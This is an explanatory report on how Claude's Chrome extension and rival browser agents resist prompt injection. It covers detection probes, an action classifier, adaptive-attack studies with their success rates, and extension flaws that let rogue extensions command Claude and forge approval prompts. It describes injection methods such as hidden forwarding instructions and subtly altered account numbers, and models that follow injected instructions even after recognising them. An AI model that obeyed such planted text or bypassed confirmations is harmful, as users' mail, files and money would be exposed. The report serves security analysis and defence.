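The probes that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.5 are small detectors, trained on the model's internal activity, that scan each page or email as Claude receives it. When a probe finds a likely injection, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. Claude still decides what to do, so a persuasive enough attack can succeed despite the warning.

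The newer safeguard is a classifier that checks outgoing actions. Before Claude opens a new site or types text into a page, the classifier compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Suppose a user asks for draft replies to some emails, and one contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The probe may miss the instruction and Claude may follow it, but the classifier could still block the forwarding because the user asked only for draft replies. Anthropic calls the combination of the probes and the classifier "auto mode".

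An attack now has to get past both layers, which Anthropic describes as failing independently. If that were strictly true, two layers that each missed one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred. In practice, their failures are probably correlated. An attack that makes a small change to something the user did ask for, such as the wording of a reply or the account number on an invoice, looks harmless as input and leads to an action that matches the request. Anthropic did not publish separate rates for the two layers in the browser test, so it's unclear how much each contributes. It also did not say in the release announcement how often the classifier blocks actions that users wanted.

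The new check also lets Anthropic ask users for approval less often. Automatic approval, an experiment in August 2025, is now the default in the version of the side panel that runs on Claude Cowork, the company's general-purpose agent. The July test used Cowork with auto mode on, so it measured a setup much closer to what people use than the August 2025 test did. Its rates also depend less on users noticing a bad request, which Willison had thought unreasonable to expect. Anthropic still tells users that "the risk is not zero" and repeats its 2025 advice to keep the extension away from sensitive information.

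### What other developers published

Few comparable figures exist for rival agents. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that four developers had published by the time of Opus 4.8. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gave one injection score, for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta reported results on AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks, for its openly downloadable Llama models. Only Anthropic gave a rate for browser use, and only it showed how attackers' success grows with repeated attempts.

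When a company doesn't publish a rate, customers can't compare its browser agent with others on the developers' own figures. The company may still have run tests, and its agent could be safer or less safe than Claude. Companies also have an incentive not to publish, because journalists can draw attention to a high rate. VentureBeat put the 31% that Anthropic measured before safeguards in the headline of its article.

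OpenAI has been more open about the limits of its defences than about their measured performance. In December 2025, two months after releasing its Atlas browser, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre had already reached a similar conclusion based on how language models work. Anthropic has not gone as far, but when it announced the general release, it called prompt injection "a moving target" and said its defences would have to keep ahead of attackers' evolving methods.

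## What outside tests and flaws in the extension showed

### Defences that had looked almost perfect

Claude's safeguards did much worse when better attackers tested them, and the same has happened to other defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Fourteen people wrote the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

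Their attackers were adaptive, revising each attack after seeing how close it came to working. The team automated this process in three ways and held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

Attacks from a standard fixed set had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against two of the defences, which rely on careful wording of the prompt, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Of four classifiers that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

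A good score on a fixed set of attacks, such as Anthropic's 0% on four known browser attacks, may only show that a defence handles the attacks it was built for. That's tolerable in most of machine learning, where new inputs tend to resemble old ones, but an attacker looks for inputs that don't. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public test sets were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

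They didn't test Claude for Chrome, but its safeguards used some of the same methods as the twelve defences they tested. One of those defences, MELON, resembles the action check that Anthropic added later, because it is designed to detect whether an action comes from the user's request or from the page. An automated attacker beat MELON 76% of the time without information about its design, and 95% of the time with that information.

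These percentages don't apply to Anthropic's product. The attackers who targeted the classifiers, for example, could see each classifier's confidence score, which someone planting text on a web page normally can't. Nasr and colleagues also considered classifiers useful because they block unsophisticated attacks with little computation.

### Three tests of newer models

Three studies from 2026 attacked Claude models directly, and their headline rates run from 0% to 31%.

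The 0% comes from Saban's 2026 paper, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*. Saban wrote attacks by hand from the descriptions in earlier papers and ran them on mock websites, including a bank, an inbox and a forum. Across Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, none of 140 attacks on multi-step tasks succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.6% for the two models together and higher for either one alone. Saban left out a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment, which removed two apparent successes.

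The system prompt made no difference in this test. Saban tried four versions on Sonnet 4.6, including one that told the model to follow any instructions on the page, and no attack worked in 24 runs. The resistance therefore seems to come from the model's training.

This resistance may not extend far beyond familiar attacks. Saban suspects that the handwritten attacks used phrasing that safety training already teaches models to reject. An automated attacker also failed in 100 runs, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack, and the whole experiment cost about $10. Anthropic's professional red-teamers, by contrast, succeeded in about half of their attempts against Sonnet 4.6 with the safeguards off. When Saban tested Sonnet 4.6 outside the browser by hiding malicious instructions in files that a coding agent loads, the attacks succeeded a third of the time on average,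 and one method worked in all 40 attempts.

Human attackers competing for prize money did somewhat better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, run by the security company Gray Swan with sponsors that included AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

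The 0.5% is hard to translate into a risk for someone using the extension. Only eight of the 41 scenarios involved operating a screen, and the rest covered coding and other tools. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information that real attackers would have to find out or guess. But most scenarios also made success harder by requiring the agent to carry out the harmful action and then give a final answer that showed no sign of it, so an attack that a user might have noticed didn't count.

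The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per submission. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and every try counted as an attempt. Across all models, about 3% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 13% of submissions. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant pace, so participants weren't running out of ideas when the competition ended.

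The highest rate comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Several of these researchers work at Perplexity, Comet's developer. They collected injections from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026 and built 32,187 test pages around them. Anthropic had hoped its pilot would supply this kind of evidence. It doesn't show how often an ordinary user meets an attack, because the team started from pages that a classifier or a keyword search had selected.

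The injections the researchers tested were weak when left unchanged, achieving their goal against Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of 1,024 tasks. The researchers then let software revise each failed attack using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts per task, and the rate rose to 30.66%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% to 65.23%, and the other five models ended between 79% and 95%. Some of the increase may come from simply trying again, because the comparison is between one unrevised attempt and up to 64 revised ones.

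Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when the attacker aimed only to change the agent's answer to the user, but on just 7.90% when the aim was to change something in an application. Sonnet 5 may be less likely to follow injected instructions that require an action than ones that only require writing a sentence.

A false answer can still do harm, for example by giving the user a fraudster's phone number as a company's support line. Anthropic's action check would probably miss this, because Claude can mislead the user without opening a site or typing into a page.

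Chen and colleagues also tested both whether a model could detect an injection and whether it followed one. On 19.74% of pages, Sonnet 5 flagged the injection when asked to look for it but followed it when given a task on the same page. This supports using a separate detector like Anthropic's probes, since the model doesn't reliably act on what it can recognise. The 19.74% figure is much higher than the 2.05% for unchanged attacks, probably because another model judged whether Sonnet 5 had followed the injection, while the 2.05% counted only attacks that met a goal fixed in advance.

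### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap between 0.5% and 31% comes from what each study counted. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by attempts, whereas Chen and colleagues counted an attack on a task as successful if any of up to 64 attempts worked. With a constant 0.57% chance of success per attempt, 64 independent attempts would have about a 31% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but the two results are closer than they look.

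The attacker's effort explains much of the rest. Saban's handwritten attacks stayed the same after they failed, and the $10 automated attacker barely had time to adapt. The model the attacker practises on also matters. Anthropic's professionals, who seldom beat Sonnet 5, had practised on Opus 4.7, whereas Chen and colleagues fitted their attacks to Sonnet 5. Somebody attacking Claude's users would also fit their attacks to the model they were targeting, so the 31% rate is the better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve against the bare model.

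The three studies measured how well the models resist attacks without Anthropic's probes or action check, and none tested the extension itself. Saban and Chen's team ran the models in their own test browsers and sandboxes, and the competition gave the models prepared conversations. Only Anthropic has published prompt-injection rates for Claude with its browser safeguards on, and the latest range from 0% to 0.3%.

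Outsiders have attacked finished products, but mostly in demonstrations, which show that an attack can work but not how often it does. For example, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, into bypassing their guardrails.

### Flaws in the extension's own software

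Anthropic's August 2025 rates cover attacks that plant text where Claude will read it. But the extension is also software that has to verify who sent a command before passing it to Claude. If it accepts an attacker's command, Claude receives it as the user's own request. Training Claude to distrust web pages doesn't help in that case, and the action check may not either, because it compares Claude's actions with a request the attacker wrote.

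Oren Yomtov of Koi Security found a flaw of this kind. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, quoted him as saying that any website could give Claude instructions as soon as the user visited it, with no click or permission prompt. The extension accepted commands from too many web addresses, and one of them hosted faulty code from another company, Arkose Labs.

Koi Security reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, eight days after Anthropic had opened the extension to all paying subscribers. Anthropic confirmed it the next day and fixed the extension on 15 January 2026. Arkose Labs repaired its part on 19 February, and Koi Security retested five days later and found everything resolved.

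After the January fix, the extension accepted such commands only from Anthropic's own site, claude.ai. It still didn't check who on the site was sending them, and other browser extensions can run code on the sites a user visits. On 27 April, LayerX reported that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude commands. Aviad Gispan, a senior researcher at the company, found the flaw, and CyberScoop also covered his work. In demonstrations, LayerX used the flaw to take source code from a private repository, share a Google Drive file with an outsider and send email as the user.

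LayerX also got past the confirmation prompts, because the attacker could give the approval in the user's place.

Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already knew of the problem from an earlier report and would remove the affected code. According to LayerX, the version released on 6 May kept that code and added new approval steps. LayerX found a way around the new steps, even for users who had told Claude to ask before acting, and called the release a partial fix.

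Two weeks later, on 21 May, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security reported two more flaws. TechRadar describes one that let any other extension start nine preset Claude tasks without a real click from the user. By then Anthropic had restricted such commands to a list of approved tasks, so attackers could no longer write their own instructions. But according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, the patch did not change who could send the commands. OODA Loop's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Extensions Read Gmail, Calendar* reports that an attacker could still reach the user's Gmail messages, Google Docs and calendar.

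Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports within a day and later closed both as resolved, but Manifold said both flaws remained in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July. On the standard ten-point severity scale, the flaw involving preset tasks scored 7.7 under the default settings and 9.6 when Claude could act without approval. If that flaw was still there at general release, the new default of automatic approval would have exposed more users to it in the riskier setting, though the newer action check would also have been running.

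BragJack, the most recent of these attacks, appeared in September 2026, after the extension's general release. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed that one malicious extension could take over the AI assistants in five products: Claude in Chrome, Comet, Opera Neon, Microsoft Edge and Google Chrome's Gemini Live. All five did too little to separate untrusted extensions from an agent with broad powers. Google and Microsoft issued patches, and Trent says the other vendors paid bounties, so it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed its extension.

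In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a related flaw in Claude Dispatch, a separate feature that lets people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. A malicious extension could use the flaw to run code on that computer. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share the design that made the attack possible.

The attacks found by LayerX, Manifold and Weizman work only if the user has already installed a malicious extension, which is a real obstacle. Such an extension could do damage without Claude, but Chrome limits it to the permissions it requests. LayerX's extension needed none because it used Claude's. Koi Security and LayerX sell protection against risky extensions, so they have a reason to stress the danger, although Anthropic confirmed Koi's finding and told LayerX it was already tracking the same issue.

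Unlike prompt injection, these are coding and design errors that developers can fix completely, as Anthropic did with the one Koi Security found. Until they do, even a 0% attack success rate for the model offers little protection.
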